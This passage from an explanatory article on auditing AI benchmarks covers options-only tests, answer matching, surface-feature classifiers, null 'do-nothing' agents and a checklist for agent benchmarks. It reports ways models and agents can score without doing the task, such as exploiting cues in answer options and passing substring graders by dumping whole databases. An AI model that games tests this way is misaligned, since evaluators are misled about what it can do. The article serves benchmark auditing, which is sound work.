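A model without special training may use only some of the cues in the options. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to predict the right answer from the options alone. They trained it on a benchmark's own training items if it had any, and otherwise on a random half of its test items, then measured accuracy on items outside the training set. The last column below shows $s$, calculated from their results.

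| Benchmark | Options per item | Accuracy from options alone | Above chance, $s$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro (college-level questions about images) | 10 | 51% | 0.46 |
| MMLU-Pro (harder version of MMLU) | 10 | 41% | 0.34 |
| SuperGPQA (graduate-level questions) | 10 | 34% | 0.27 |
| MMLU | 4 | 39% | 0.19 |
| HellaSwag | 4 | 87% | 0.83 |
| GoldenSwag (corrected subset of HellaSwag) | 4 | 93% | 0.91 |
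| TruthfulQA v2 (common misconceptions) | 2 | 83% | 0.66 |

The 51% result on MMMU-Pro is striking because the model saw neither the image nor the question, and the benchmark already excludes questions that text-only models could answer. The figure may be too high, though, because Chandak and colleagues combined the benchmark's standard and vision subsets, and the vision subset repeats the standard questions as screenshots. A random split could therefore put one copy of a question in the training half and the other in the test half.

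One MMLU-Pro item shows what such a classifier can learn. The question is about the total change in entropy when a sample of nitrogen doubles its volume in a reversible expansion. Nine of the ten options are numbers followed by the unit J/K, and the right answer is a bare 0. Solving the problem requires knowing that a reversible process leaves the combined entropy of the gas and its surroundings unchanged, but someone who has never studied chemistry can pick 0 because it is the only option without a unit.

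MMLU-Pro adds wrong options written by GPT-4 Turbo, raising the number of options per question from four to ten. The additions were meant to make the benchmark harder, but on the common scale the trained classifier scores higher from MMLU-Pro's options alone than from MMLU's. Raman and colleagues found the opposite for nearly all the conventional models they tested without such training. Both results can be true if the added options contain regularities that a model has to learn from examples. Qwen3-4B itself scored only 23% on MMLU-Pro before the fine-tuning. Training can thus teach a model a shortcut that it didn't use at first, as shash42 warned.

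### Why filtering fails

Dropping the items that a model can answer without the question may not be a reliable fix. GoldenSwag is a subset of HellaSwag selected to reduce such faults. Given only the options, untrained models scored lower on GoldenSwag than on HellaSwag, but the trained classifier scored higher.

Ovcharov tested the repair by showing Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 only the options of all 11,990 items in the Ukrainian examination, eight times each in random order. He then removed every item that Haiku got right at least five times, which a model guessing blindly would do on 2.7% of items. Haiku scored 20.4% on the remaining 8,128 items, which is below chance. But without the questions, GPT-5.6 scored 51.5% on those items and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 49.3%. These scores were 26.5 and 24 percentage points higher than the models' preferences for certain answer positions would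 explain. Two other models also had sizeable excesses, while the remaining 14 had excesses of at most about 3 points.

The examination has been public since July 2024, so the strongest models might have memorized it. Ovcharov checked by hiding one wrong option and asking the models to reproduce it, since its wording can't be derived from the law. Gemini 3.1 Pro came close to the exact words in 8.6% of cases, which suggests some exposure. However, it was no more likely to answer those items correctly without the question than it was to answer the others. This is good evidence against memorization as the main cause, though testing an equally strong model with a training cutoff before July 2024 would be better.

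The same test gave very different results on a Swiss benchmark, LEXam. GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both scored 22.8% on its four-option items without the question. The options there are phrases such as "i and iii", which refer to statements listed in the question and mean nothing without it. The Ukrainian options are complete legal statements. One item, about what a child under 14 may do alone, offers both "perform minor everyday transactions" and "perform various everyday transactions". Only the first uses the wording of the civil code. A model that picks it without seeing the question has not worked out what the examiner asked, but it has still used some knowledge of the law.

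### Removing the options instead

Chandak and colleagues propose giving a model the question without the options. The model writes its own answer, and a second model checks whether that answer means the same as the reference answer. They call this *answer matching*. The second model doesn't have to solve the problem, so its task is easier than grading without a reference.

To compare answer matching with human grading, two of the researchers independently graded about 1,600 responses by four models to questions from MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions. They kept only questions that both considered specific enough to answer without options and that had a single right answer. This left 493 questions from MMLU-Pro and 126 from GPQA Diamond. They measured agreement with Scott's π,

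$$\pi = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e},$$

where $P_o$ is the share of responses on which two graders agree and $P_e$ is the share expected by chance. The best matching models agreed with a human grader about as well as the two humans agreed with each other. Ordinary multiple-choice scoring agreed much less.

The MATH benchmark of competition problems allows a comparison without human graders, since software can check whether two mathematical answers are equal. Chandak and colleagues graded the answers of one model, Qwen2.5-7B, in several ways:

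| Method | Agreement with the software (Scott's π) |
|---|---|
| Small model (Qwen3, 1.7 billion parameters) with the reference answer | 0.97 |
| Large model (DeepSeek V3) with the reference answer | 0.98 |
| The same large model without the reference answer | 0.72 |
| Tested model judges each option separately as true or false | 0.43 |
| Ordinary multiple choice | 0.26 |

In 85% of the cases where multiple choice disagreed with the software, multiple choice marked the model correct on a question it had failed when writing its own answer. Judging each option separately gave an overall accuracy of about 50%, close to the 52% from answer matching, but the low agreement shows that many of the verdicts on individual questions were wrong.

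Requiring models to write their answers can also change conclusions about them. On the questions kept from GPQA Diamond, accuracy fell by more than 20 percentage points and several models changed places in the ranking. But answer matching covers fewer questions. The selection removed more than half of them and left relatively few in law, history and psychology, where a question often has several defensible answers. Chandak and colleagues also didn't test whether a model could get credit from the matcher by giving a vague answer or listing several.

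### Available shortcuts and used ones

A high options-only score shows that a solver can answer the items correctly without the question, but a model that sees the question may not use that shortcut. GPT-5.6 scored 95.8% on a sample of Ovcharov's filtered items when it saw the questions. It might have answered all of them from its knowledge of the law, including those it could also have guessed from the options. Subtracting the options-only score from the full score therefore doesn't give the model's real skill.

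Balepur and Rudinger (2024), in *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?*, designed a test of what models do when they see both the question and the options. They built a *contrast set* of paired questions that have the same two options but different answers. In their example, the options are "the sun" and "the rain", and each is the right answer to one of the two questions. A model that prefers "the sun" because of some cue in the options' wording will get one question right and the other wrong.

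Balepur and Rudinger built their contrast set from existing questions, since new ones might have differed in style. They searched 7,611 items from six benchmarks, mostly of commonsense reasoning, for pairs in which each item's right answer was also a wrong option in the other, allowing for small differences such as "rain" and "rainfall". This gave them a contrast set of 820 questions. They ranked 12 models on the original items and on the contrast set, showing both question and options. Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, was 0.88 with five solved examples in the prompt and 0.91 with ten. Twelve models form 66 pairs, so a tau of 0.88 means that only about four pairs changed order. They conclude that none of the models owed its high rank mainly to option cues, even though many of them beat chance when shown only the options.

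This is strong evidence about the ranking of those models, but weaker evidence about their scores. If all 12 had relied on cues to the same degree, they would all have lost accuracy on the contrast set and kept their order. Accuracy on the two sets is hard to compare because the original items have up to eight options and the contrast items have two. The models also predate the widespread use of reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering.

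Raman and colleagues found signs that later models use the options when they see the question. They gave 27 models the same questions with and without options. Models with more than about 50 billion parameters scored 30 to 40 percentage points higher when they saw the options before reasoning. Working out an answer and then picking the nearest option explained only about 23% of the cases in which a reasoning model was right with options and wrong without them.

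Part of that gap has causes other than shortcuts. The options show what form the answer should take, and the strict automatic grader for written answers could fail a number for being stated too precisely. When models saw the options only after reasoning, their multiple-choice scores remained a good guide to how well they did without options. An auditor who has to keep the multiple-choice format can also hold back the options until the model has reasoned, although a reasoning model may reason again once it sees them.

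Another way to measure how much the options help models is to make the options less useful. Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated*, took five questions about the same passage, put all 20 options in one list, and had models choose an answer from it for each question. A model that recognises the right answer should score just as well, but one that finds it by ruling out three poor options now has many more to rule out. On QuALITY, a benchmark of questions about long texts, Gemini 3.8 Flash fell only from 95.5% to 92.3%, while the much weaker Qwen2.5-7B fell from 70.4% to 46.7%.

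The longer list was not itself the problem, because every text model did at least as well as in ordinary multiple choice when the researchers replaced the wrong options with right answers to questions about other passages. The researchers had the models answer with as little reasoning as the settings allowed, so the figures may not hold for models that reason at length. But the figures are consistent with Ovcharov's results. Strong models can get the most out of the options when the question is missing, even though they may need the options least when the question is shown.

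### Cues or reasoning?

A model can use some of the skill an item was written to test even when it answers without seeing the question. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, looked for this in the reasoning that models write before they answer. They ran 12 models on 1,000 items each from ARC, MMLU and SuperGPQA, with and without the question, and with and without written reasoning. Reasoning improved accuracy in most of the 36 model-benchmark combinations when the question was shown, but in only 15 when it was hidden. All the models still beat chance without the question, and GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC.

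The researchers then read 180 pieces of reasoning about ARC items, half leading to right answers and half to wrong ones. Some relied on shallow cues, such as when one model chose 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. In others, the model recalled a relevant fact, ruled out a false statement (that spiders eat grass) or tried to work out the missing question. Shallow cues were more common in the reasoning that led to wrong answers. When a model guessed the question and chose correctly, its guess matched the original 83% of the time, compared with 9% when it chose wrongly.

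The 83% is less impressive than it looks, because a model that picks the right option for a bad reason and then thinks of a question to fit it will also tend to produce something close to the original. A model's written reasoning also may not show how it reached its answer. In the researchers' checks, GPT-5 could predict a model's choice from its reasoning more than 90% of the time, and models mentioned cues that the researchers had planted. Balepur and colleagues still treat the reasoning only as soft evidence.

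Testing a model on the options alone can help an auditor repair an item. One ARC question was about which of four things could best demonstrate an exothermic reaction, which gives off heat: a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan or a glass bottle. Without the question, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the car engine because it was the only thing not found in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the car engine with a gas stove, which is also a correct answer, the model chose the glass bottle.

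### BenchMarker

*BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) automatically checks whether models can answer an item through a shortcut in its options or by working out the missing question. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet each try to answer the item from its options and then guess the question. Another language model compares the guessed question with the original. BenchMarker flags a shortcut only if the majority vote is correct and the questions don't match. On 271 items, the best judge, GPT-5, agreed with human annotators 82% of the time. Labelling every item as free of shortcuts would have agreed with them 64% of the time.

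Because of the extra condition, BenchMarker flagged only 6% of TruthfulQA items, although the three models could answer 83% from the options alone. It flagged 31% of items in HellaSwag and 12% in each of MMLU and MMLU-Pro. These shares can't be compared with the accuracies of Chandak's trained classifier, which include lucky guesses and don't depend on whether a model could work out the question.

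BenchMarker may miss some real shortcuts. The models choose an option before they guess the question, so a model can choose based on a shallow cue and then guess a question that matches the original. BenchMarker then passes the item as sound. The comparison with human annotators can't reveal this problem, because they also judged only whether the guessed and original questions matched.

Balepur and colleagues also checked whether the flagged items were easier for ten models that saw the full question. Pooled across the 12 benchmarks, accuracy was about 77% on both flagged and unflagged items. The models did worse on the flagged items in TruthfulQA (60% versus 78%) and slightly better on those in SuperGPQA. If the models had relied heavily on these shortcuts, the flagged items should generally have been easier. However, the flagged items may be harder for other reasons, such as unclear wording,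 which could hide some benefit from the shortcuts. Removing the flagged items left the ranking of the ten models unchanged, whereas removing items with two or more writing errors moved some models by two places.

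## Predicting answers from surface features

Many items have no answer options that an auditor could show without the question. In one common type of coding item, for example, the model reads a function and decides whether it contains a security flaw. The auditor can still reduce each item to features that shouldn't determine the answer, such as its length, how often each word occurs or which objects it mentions. If a simple classifier can predict the answer key from these features, the benchmark probably contains a shortcut. The test often runs on a laptop, and the auditor can usually see which feature predicted the answers.

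### Why the classifier needs new items

Suppose a benchmark asks whether each of ten functions is faulty, and the auditor suspects that length gives the answer away. These are invented data:

| Lines | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 21 | 22 | 23 | 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty? | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | no | no | yes |

Six of the ten are faulty, so always answering "faulty" scores 60%. A classifier has found something only if it beats this *majority baseline*.

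The auditor tries two classifiers. One stores the ten line counts with their answers and labels a function faulty if its line count isn't stored. The other labels a function faulty if it is shorter than a cut-off chosen to make the fewest mistakes. On these ten functions, the stored list scores 100% and the cut-off scores 80%. But the stored list would score 100% even if the answers were random, because no two functions have the same length.

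The auditor can detect this problem with *cross-validation*, which involves dividing the functions into five pairs, fitting each classifier to four pairs, testing it on the fifth, and repeating this until every pair has been used for testing. The stored list now scores 60%, the same as the baseline, because it doesn't contain any of the line counts it is tested on. The cut-off still scores 80%. (The pairs here are 4 and 5 lines, 6 and 21, 7 and 22, 8 and 23, and 9 and 24, and the cut-off lies halfway between the short and the long functions.) The 80% score is still weak evidence, since a classifier with a 60% chance of being right on each function would get at least eight out of ten right about one time in six. On 500 functions, a score of 80% would be very unlikely to result from luck.

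If the training and test parts share duplicate questions, a classifier that only memorizes answers can still score well. Such duplicates may have inflated the MMMU-Pro result.

### Finding vulnerabilities in single functions

The best-known cases come from research on detecting vulnerabilities, flaws that an attacker can exploit. These cases involve models much weaker than today's and are now mainly of historical interest.

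In *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020) examined the dataset for VulDeePecker, a neural network that classifies code snippets as vulnerable or safe. They read a random sample by hand and noticed that some buffer sizes seemed to occur in only one class. (A buffer is a block of memory reserved for data, and writing past its end is a classic vulnerability.) They then counted across the whole dataset and found that 115 of the 116 buffers of size 32 were in safe snippets, as were 96 of the 100 buffers of size 1,024. Overall, about 74% of the 39,757 snippets were safe.

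But these sizes can't explain much of VulDeePecker's score, because they are rare and preprocessing replaced numbers with placeholders before the code reached the network. Stronger evidence comes from a linear classifier, which added up a weight for every run of three consecutive symbols in the code. With both systems set to raise false alarms on 2.9% of the safe snippets, the linear classifier found 96.3% of the vulnerable ones and VulDeePecker found 81.8%. The linear classifier cannot follow a value from one line to a distant one, so a high score on this dataset does not require following the logic of the code. Arp and colleagues think VulDeePecker was probably also just combining telltale symbols.

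Risse, Liu and Böhme (2024), in *Top Score on the Wrong Exam*, asked whether the task of detecting vulnerable functions could be done at all. Of 81 papers on the subject from leading venues between 2020 and 2024, 88% had models judge single functions. The datasets usually came from security fixes. Researchers labelled the earlier version of every function that a fix had changed as vulnerable, and treated other functions as secure. Two security researchers spent more than 150 hours checking 300 functions labelled vulnerable, 100 from each of three popular datasets. Only 151 contained the flaw: 39 from BigVul, 47 from Devign and 65 from DiverseVul. Programmers had often changed the others only to keep them consistent with the repair.

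The researchers then found that none of the 151 flaws could be established from the function's own code alone. One function, for example, divides by a number it receives from elsewhere in the program and crashes if that number is zero. Whether this can happen depends on whether the code that calls the function checks the number first. The researchers also took 90 functions labeled "secure" and were able to imagine surrounding code that would make 82 of them vulnerable.

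This rules out certainty but still allows informed guesses. A function that divides by an unchecked number is more likely to be vulnerable than one that checks it, and a model that detects the missing check is using some of the target skill. Risse and colleagues therefore also tested how well a classifier could do without understanding the code, by giving it only the number of times each word occurred in a function.

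The field usually reports results as F1, which combines precision $P$ (the share of flagged functions that are vulnerable) and recall $R$ (the share of vulnerable functions that the model flags):

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

A rule that flags every function as vulnerable has a recall of 1 and a precision of $v$, the proportion that actually are, so its F1 is $2v/(1+v)$. The table adds this baseline to the published results, assuming each test set has the same proportion of vulnerable functions as its whole dataset.

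| Dataset | Share vulnerable | F1 from flagging everything | F1 from word counts | Best published F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigVul | 4.5% | 0.09 | 0.86 | 0.96 |
| Devign | 47.9% | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.68 |
| DiverseVul | 5.4% | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.48 |

The BigVul result is strong evidence against the benchmark. Risse and colleagues present the Devign result as similar evidence, but flagging everything as vulnerable would score slightly higher than word counts there, and the best published model would barely beat that rule. Accuracy is more informative for Devign. Word counts reach 63.2%, compared with 52.1% for always answering "secure" and 67.6% for the best published model, so they do carry useful information on Devign, though they were almost useless on DiverseVul.

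The BigVul figure may reflect duplicated code as well as telltale words. Ding, Fu and colleagues (2024) found in *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models* that 12.7% of the vulnerable functions in BigVul's test set also appear in its training set, identical except for spacing. A classifier can recognise these copies from their word counts, much as the stored list matched line counts.

### What newer vulnerability benchmarks changed

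Ding and colleagues built a replacement, PrimeVul. They removed the copies and put the most recent fixes in the test set, so that no model could learn from later code. They called a function vulnerable only if it was the sole function changed by a fix or if the public record of the vulnerability pointed to it. When they checked samples by hand, 86% of the labels from the first rule and 92% from the second were correct, compared with 25% for BigVul in an earlier check. StarCoder2, a model with 7 billion parameters, had an F1 of 68.26% when they trained and tested it on BigVul. The same trained model scored 3.09% on PrimeVul. Part of that drop comes from training and testing on different datasets, since StarCoder2 reached 18.05% after training on PrimeVul.

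PrimeVul also pairs vulnerable functions with their repaired versions. A model gets credit for a pair only if it flags the vulnerable version and clears the repaired one. The two versions share most of their text, so associating vulnerability with one project or kind of function no longer helps.

Length is still a surface cue in pairs, though. Cichoń and Dmitruk (2026), in *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model*, pooled 5,705 pairs and found that the repaired version was longer in 87.5% of them, because a repair usually adds code. Anyone who saw both versions together could usually identify the vulnerable one by picking the shorter. These benchmarks prevent that comparison by showing the versions one at a time. Length also explains part of the accuracy of a classifier based on word counts, which ranked the vulnerable version as more suspicious than its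 repair in 73% of all pairs but in only 64% of the 564 pairs whose versions had nearly the same length. When Cichoń and Dmitruk shuffled the labels as a control, accuracy was between 42% and 50%, as expected if no information about the answers leaks into the procedure.

They also ran seven large or commercially available models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.8, on six sets of pairs. Tossing a coin for each function would get 25% of the pairs right, and no model did better than that on any set. The models mostly gave the same verdict on both versions. GPT-5.2 had the highest or joint highest F1 on five of the six sets, largely because it flagged nearly every function, but it got only 8% to 12% of the pairs right on those five. Many of these functions may be impossible to judge without the surrounding code, so the low pair scores don't show that the models can't find vulnerabilities.

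Some newer benchmarks supply the surrounding code. *DREA* (2026) introduces RepoPairBench, which has 100 Python pairs, each with the full repository before and after the repair. *Beyond the Diff* (Ouchebara, 2026) presents VulSpot, which also adds surrounding code and rates the reliability of doubtful labels instead of discarding them. CyberGym-E2E tests its labels by running the program. According to *DeepDiff* (2026), it keeps an item only if a particular input triggers the flaw before the repair but not after.

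VentiVul, the benchmark in *From Lab to Reality* (2025), keeps vulnerable functions about as rare as they are in the affected source files. Only 263 of its 13,326 functions are vulnerable, so a model that always answered "not vulnerable" would be about 98% accurate, and an accuracy score means little without that baseline. Adding more context to a dataset doesn't remove surface cues. Risse and colleagues point out that models which ignored the context did well on the old datasets, so an auditor still has to test the new ones for cues.

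### Training on the test set

Visual reasoning benchmarks are supposed to require looking at a picture or video. Their developers often check this by running a model without the visual input, but this shows only what the model can already answer. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, recommend finding out what a model could learn to answer without the visual input.

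A text-only language model, Qwen2-7B, trains on the questions, options and correct answers for four fifths of a benchmark's items, then answers the remaining fifth without images. This is repeated with a different fifth held out each time, so that after five rounds every item has a score from a model that never trained on it. For a multiple-choice item, the score is the probability that the model gives to the correct option. For a numerical item, it measures how close the model's answer is to the correct number. A high score means that a solver could probably answer the item without seeing the images, and the average over all items is the benchmark's overall score. The procedure takes about 36 minutes on one high-end chip for the 5,130 items of VSI-Bench, whose questions are about objects and distances in videos of rooms.

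| Benchmark | Score without images, before training | After training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench (space and distance in videos) | 24.7 | 42.7 | 17.9 |
| CV-Bench (counting, position and depth in images) | 47.3 | 60.3 | 13.1 |
| MMStar (items selected to require the image) | 24.2 | 29.5 | 5.4 |
| VideoMME (general questions about videos) | 29.2 | 33.4 | 4.1 |
| MMMU (college-level questions with images) | 34.2 | 33.6 | −0.7 |

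Benchmarks with similar scores before training can gain different amounts from it. The model's score rose from 25.5 to 39.1 on VSI-Bench's multiple-choice items, but only from 24.2 to 29.5 on MMStar. Training on MMMU's items didn't help, but GPT-4o still answered 52.3% of its multiple-choice questions correctly without the image, probably because it already knew the facts.

The patterns behind the large gains are simple. Over half of the correct answers to VSI-Bench's counting questions are "2". In CV-Bench's questions about which of two objects is closer, books are the right answer in 60 of the 64 questions that mention them, while bookcases are never the right answer in the 42 that mention them. Brown and colleagues also trained a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, on hand-picked features. For questions about an object's size, it relied almost entirely on the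 typical size of that kind of object. Dishwashers in VSI-Bench average 90.4 cm along their longest side, with a standard deviation of only 3.4 cm, so a model can estimate a dishwasher's size without the video.

A model can learn such patterns without seeing the test items. Brown and colleagues generated 10,000 new questions about other rooms with VSI-Bench's own templates and trained LLaVA-Video-7B, a model that can process video, on them. Its VSI-Bench score rose by 20.4 points with video, from 36.7 to 57.1, and by 18.8 points without video, from 25.9 to 44.7. Because training helped almost as much when the model couldn't see the room, the gain with video doesn't show that it became much better at spatial reasoning. The model may still have used the video when it had it, since learning a shortcut doesn't mean always using it.

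The researchers then removed the 54% of items that their hand-written filters marked as most predictable. The trained model's score fell to 32.0 without video but only to 48.7 with it, so the gap widened from 12.4 to 16.7 points. Removing the same number of items at random left the gap at 12.4 on average, which shows that the choice of items mattered. The filters also changed what the benchmark tests, because they removed 86% of the medium-difficulty questions about relative direction and only 2% of the easy ones. Brown and colleagues released the remaining items as a separate benchmark and warn that pruning can create new patterns among the remaining answers.

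The procedure can inflate a classifier's score in two ways. First, several questions often concern the same room, and a random split can place them in both the training and held-out parts, so the classifier benefits from patterns they share. When Brown and colleagues kept all questions about a room together, the random forest's score fell from 43.0 to 38.8, although the language model's gain barely changed. Second, a feature can accidentally contain the answer, for example if it records how often the held-out item's correct answer occurs in the training part. To detect this, the auditor shuffles the answers to the held-out items and recomputes the features. If a feature's value changes, it was using the answers.

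### Checks before using or releasing a benchmark

Sometimes a single rule can pick out most of the right answers. *Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* (2026) presents a method for telling right answers from wrong ones by a model's internal activity. Before choosing benchmarks, the researchers tried a rule that always picks the shortest answer. In their setup, each question in TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and HaluEval, a test for made-up answers, came with one right and one wrong answer, so guessing would score 50%. The rule scored 88.8% on TriviaQA and 95.9% on HaluEval, and the researchers dropped both benchmarks. HaluEval's right answers, which people wrote, were on average 11.6 tokens (words or word pieces) shorter than its wrong answers, which a model wrote.

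They kept 12 others because the rule scored below chance on all of them. But a score below chance doesn't rule out a length cue, because a correct answer that is rarely the shortest is also predictable. In Story Cloze, which offers two endings to a short story, the rule scored 39.3%, so picking the longer ending would score about 61% if no two endings had the same length. Ties may account for much of the shortfall, especially in benchmarks whose wrong answers are small edits of the right one. Reporting ties separately and also testing the longest answer would have shown whether length predicts the correct answer.

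*PetriBench* (Koussios, Jäger and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of its own benchmark for shortcuts. A Petri net is a diagram in which tokens move between places according to fixed rules. The benchmark's questions include whether a net can reach a state in which nothing can move, and the fewest steps needed to collect a given number of tokens in one place. Because a program generates the nets, those with different answers might also differ in some trivial way, such as size.

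Koussios and colleagues counted the places, tokens, connections and other simple quantities in each net, and trained a separate linear model to predict the answers to each of the six question types. They used cross-validation and tuned each model only on its training part, so the held-out items couldn't influence the settings. Accuracy ranged from 4.83 percentage points below a trivial baseline to 4.00 points above it. The largest gain was on questions about whether a given move can ever happen. There were 600 of these across the three difficulty levels, which gives a standard error of about 2 points, so the gain is at the edge of what chance would produce. Picking the largest of six results also makes a chance gain more likely. The gain could still reflect a small real cue, but such a cue would give away few answers.

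### What a failed search leaves open

Koussios and colleagues' classifiers received only totals, so they would have missed any characteristic arrangement of connections that the generator uses whenever it builds a net that gets stuck. The researchers claim only that basic size and token statistics don't predict the answers.

The classifier may also be too simple for the pattern. Suppose a benchmark has equal numbers of short and long functions, half of each with comments, and the faulty ones are the short functions with comments and the long ones without. Neither length nor comments alone predicts faults, so a standard linear classifier would give both features a weight of zero and do no better than guessing, while a rule that combined them would always be right. On real data, Brown and colleagues' two methods mostly flagged different items. Of the 200 VSI-Bench items that the language model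 ranked as most exploitable, only 68 were among the random forest's top 1,000, compared with about 39 expected by chance. The two rankings used somewhat different scores, which may explain part of the disagreement.

Rare cues are easy to miss even with the right features. If a cue reveals the answer to 4% of the items in a yes/no benchmark and the classifier guesses on the rest, its accuracy rises from 50% to 52%. On 500 items, that gain is less than one standard error. A classifier that is not given the images also cannot detect a cue inside them, such as brighter pictures whenever the answer is "left".

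An auditor can plant a cue, such as a blank line added to some of the faulty functions, and check how common it has to be before the classifier finds it. This measures how much the search would have missed.

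## Running agents that do no work

Many newer benchmarks test *agents*, models that work in many steps with tools such as a command line, a web browser or a company's booking system. The grader usually examines the state the agent leaves behind, such as the files on a disk or the entries in a database. Just as an auditor can check multiple-choice items by hiding the question, an auditor can check these benchmarks with a *null test*, which runs an agent that does nothing useful and counts how many items it passes.

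Benchmark developers have a good reason to grade the final state, because two competent agents may reach the same result by different steps, and a grader that required particular steps would fail one of them. Epoch AI notes that in OSWorld, where agents operate a desktop computer, a model isn't penalized for reaching the target state in an unexpected way. But checking only the final state doesn't show how it came about, so an agent that does nothing passes any task whose target state is the same as its starting state.

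### Which agents to run

The simplest null agent returns nothing and stops. It passes every item whose starting state already meets the target, and every item whose grader accepts an empty reply. An auditor could find many of these items by reading the answer key, but running the agent also tests the grader's code.

Another null agent gives the same answer every time. About 8% of OSWorld's 361 tasks are impossible by design, usually because they require something the application can't do, and the agent is supposed to report this. An agent that reported every task as impossible should therefore pass about 29 tasks without using the computer.

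The auditor should also run an agent that lists every possible answer. Many graders use *substring matching*, which checks only whether the required text appears somewhere in the reply, so an agent can pass by returning the whole database.

A grader should fail agents that do no work, but those failures are reassuring only if correct work passes, since a broken grader could reject everything. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026), a study of programs that write graders automatically, therefore also ran each task's reference solution. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of command-line tasks, half of the 66 reference solutions failed, gave no verdict or couldn't run on the study's machines, so failing a do-nothing agent on those tasks wouldn't have shown that the grader worked. The do-nothing agent failed all 72 usable tasks from Terminal-Bench and its scientific counterpart, TB-Science. It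 also failed all 138 SWE-bench Verified items that gave stable results, as expected, since each has fail-to-pass tests, which fail on the unmodified code.

### Refund requests in τ-bench

The null test's best-known result concerns *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark in which agents serve the customers of an invented shop and an invented airline, with a language model playing the customer. The agent gets a written policy and tools for reading and changing the company's database. It passes if the final database matches the one correct result and its messages contain any required text. For example, one shopper wants to return a water bottle and know how much money different choices would save. The database must show the return and no other change, and the agent's messages must contain "54.04" and "41.64".

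An agent that does nothing fails that task. But some airline customers ask for things that the policy forbids, such as a refund on a non-refundable ticket. A good agent looks up the ticket, sees that it is non-refundable and refuses, which leaves the database unchanged. Many of these tasks don't require the agent to say anything in particular, so an agent that never replies also passes, because it too leaves the database unchanged.

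Zhu and colleagues ran one agent that returned immediately and another that output all the data. The counts below are calculated from their percentages and the number of tasks that Yao and colleagues list.

| | Airline | Retail |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 50 | 115 |
| Passes by doing nothing | 19 (38%) | 7 (6%) |
| Passes by outputting all the data | 20 (40%) | 11 (9.6%) |
| GPT-4o in the original experiments | about 35% | about 61% |

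Outputting everything adds a few tasks that leave the database unchanged but require some text, which can be as short as "4".

GPT-4o was not the only model to do worse than an agent that did nothing. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reports results for 14 models on 50 public airline tasks. Claude Opus 4.1 passed 54%, but GPT-5 passed 30% and DeepSeek R1 only 10%. If the same 19 tasks could be passed by doing nothing, R1 failed at least 14 of them, since it passed only five tasks in all. An agent can fail such a task by granting a request it should refuse. Agents can therefore score below the null score, so subtracting it from their scores makes no sense and would leave GPT-4o with minus 3%.

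Yao and colleagues also introduced a stricter measure, pass^k, to reward reliability. It is the chance that an agent passes the same task in all $k$ attempts. GPT-4o's retail score falls from about 61% for one attempt to about 25% for eight. An agent that does nothing behaves the same way every time, so its score on the airline tasks stays at 38% for any $k$.

Suppose an agent passes 25 of the 50 airline tasks. At most 19 of those passes can be on tasks that need no work, so it passed at least 6 of the other 31. It could also have failed all 19 by granting every forbidden request, in which case it passed 25 of the 31. Its success rate on the tasks that require more than silence is somewhere between 19% and 81%. In general, if an agent passes $p$ of $n$ tasks and a null agent passes $z$, the number of passes on the remaining tasks lies between

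$$\max(0,\; p - z) \quad \text{and} \quad \min(p,\; n - z).$$

Publishing the result for each task would replace this range with an exact count. Someone would still have to read the conversations to see whether the agent earned its passes on the 19 tasks by looking up the ticket and refusing. Dropping those tasks would make the score easier to interpret, but it would also remove most of the benchmark's tests of whether an agent can refuse a request, which is a large part of following a policy.

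### The Agentic Benchmark Checklist

Zhu and colleagues ran these agents as part of a wider study. They listed the benchmarks that eight AI companies had used to present models released between January 2024 and March 2025, and added some that had won academic awards. Of the 78 benchmarks, 25 required multi-step reasoning or running commands. They studied 17 of those 25, along with published reports of faults and advice from fields such as software testing, and combined what they learned with their own experience of building benchmarks.

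The resulting Agentic Benchmark Checklist has 43 yes-or-no checks. Ten concern task validity, such as whether the agent is kept away from the answers and whether a program can solve every task. Another 20 concern outcome validity and depend on the type of grader. For substring matching, they include whether an agent could pass by guessing or by listing every answer. The other 13 concern what the developers report.

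The researchers applied the checklist to ten openly available benchmarks, chosen because they were popular and covered different skills. The table, from Zhu and colleagues' project website, gives the percentage of applicable checks that each benchmark met.

| Benchmark | Work it contains | Task validity | Outcome validity | Reporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Cybersecurity challenges | 100 | 100 | 69.2 |
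| MLE-bench | Machine-learning competitions | 90 | 100 | 92.3 |
| GAIA | Questions for a general assistant | 60 | 100 | 53.8 |
| τ-bench | Customer service | 100 | 50 | 46.2 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Resolving GitHub issues | 100 | 50 | 30.8 |
| OSWorld | Operating a desktop computer | 80 | 66.7 | 46.2 |
| SWE-Lancer | Software jobs | 80 | 50 | 53.8 |
| BIRD | Writing database queries | 60 | 50 | 46.2 |
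| WebArena | Using websites | 40 | 50 | 46.2 |
| KernelBench | Writing programs for graphics chips | 80 | 0 | 53.8 |

Seven of the ten benchmarks fall short on task validity, seven on outcome validity and all ten on reporting. These counts give minor and serious faults the same weight. MLE-bench falls short on task validity only because its instructions don't give the versions of tools such as Python. SWE-Lancer and OSWorld both get 80% for task validity, even though an agent could pass all of SWE-Lancer's tasks without doing them.

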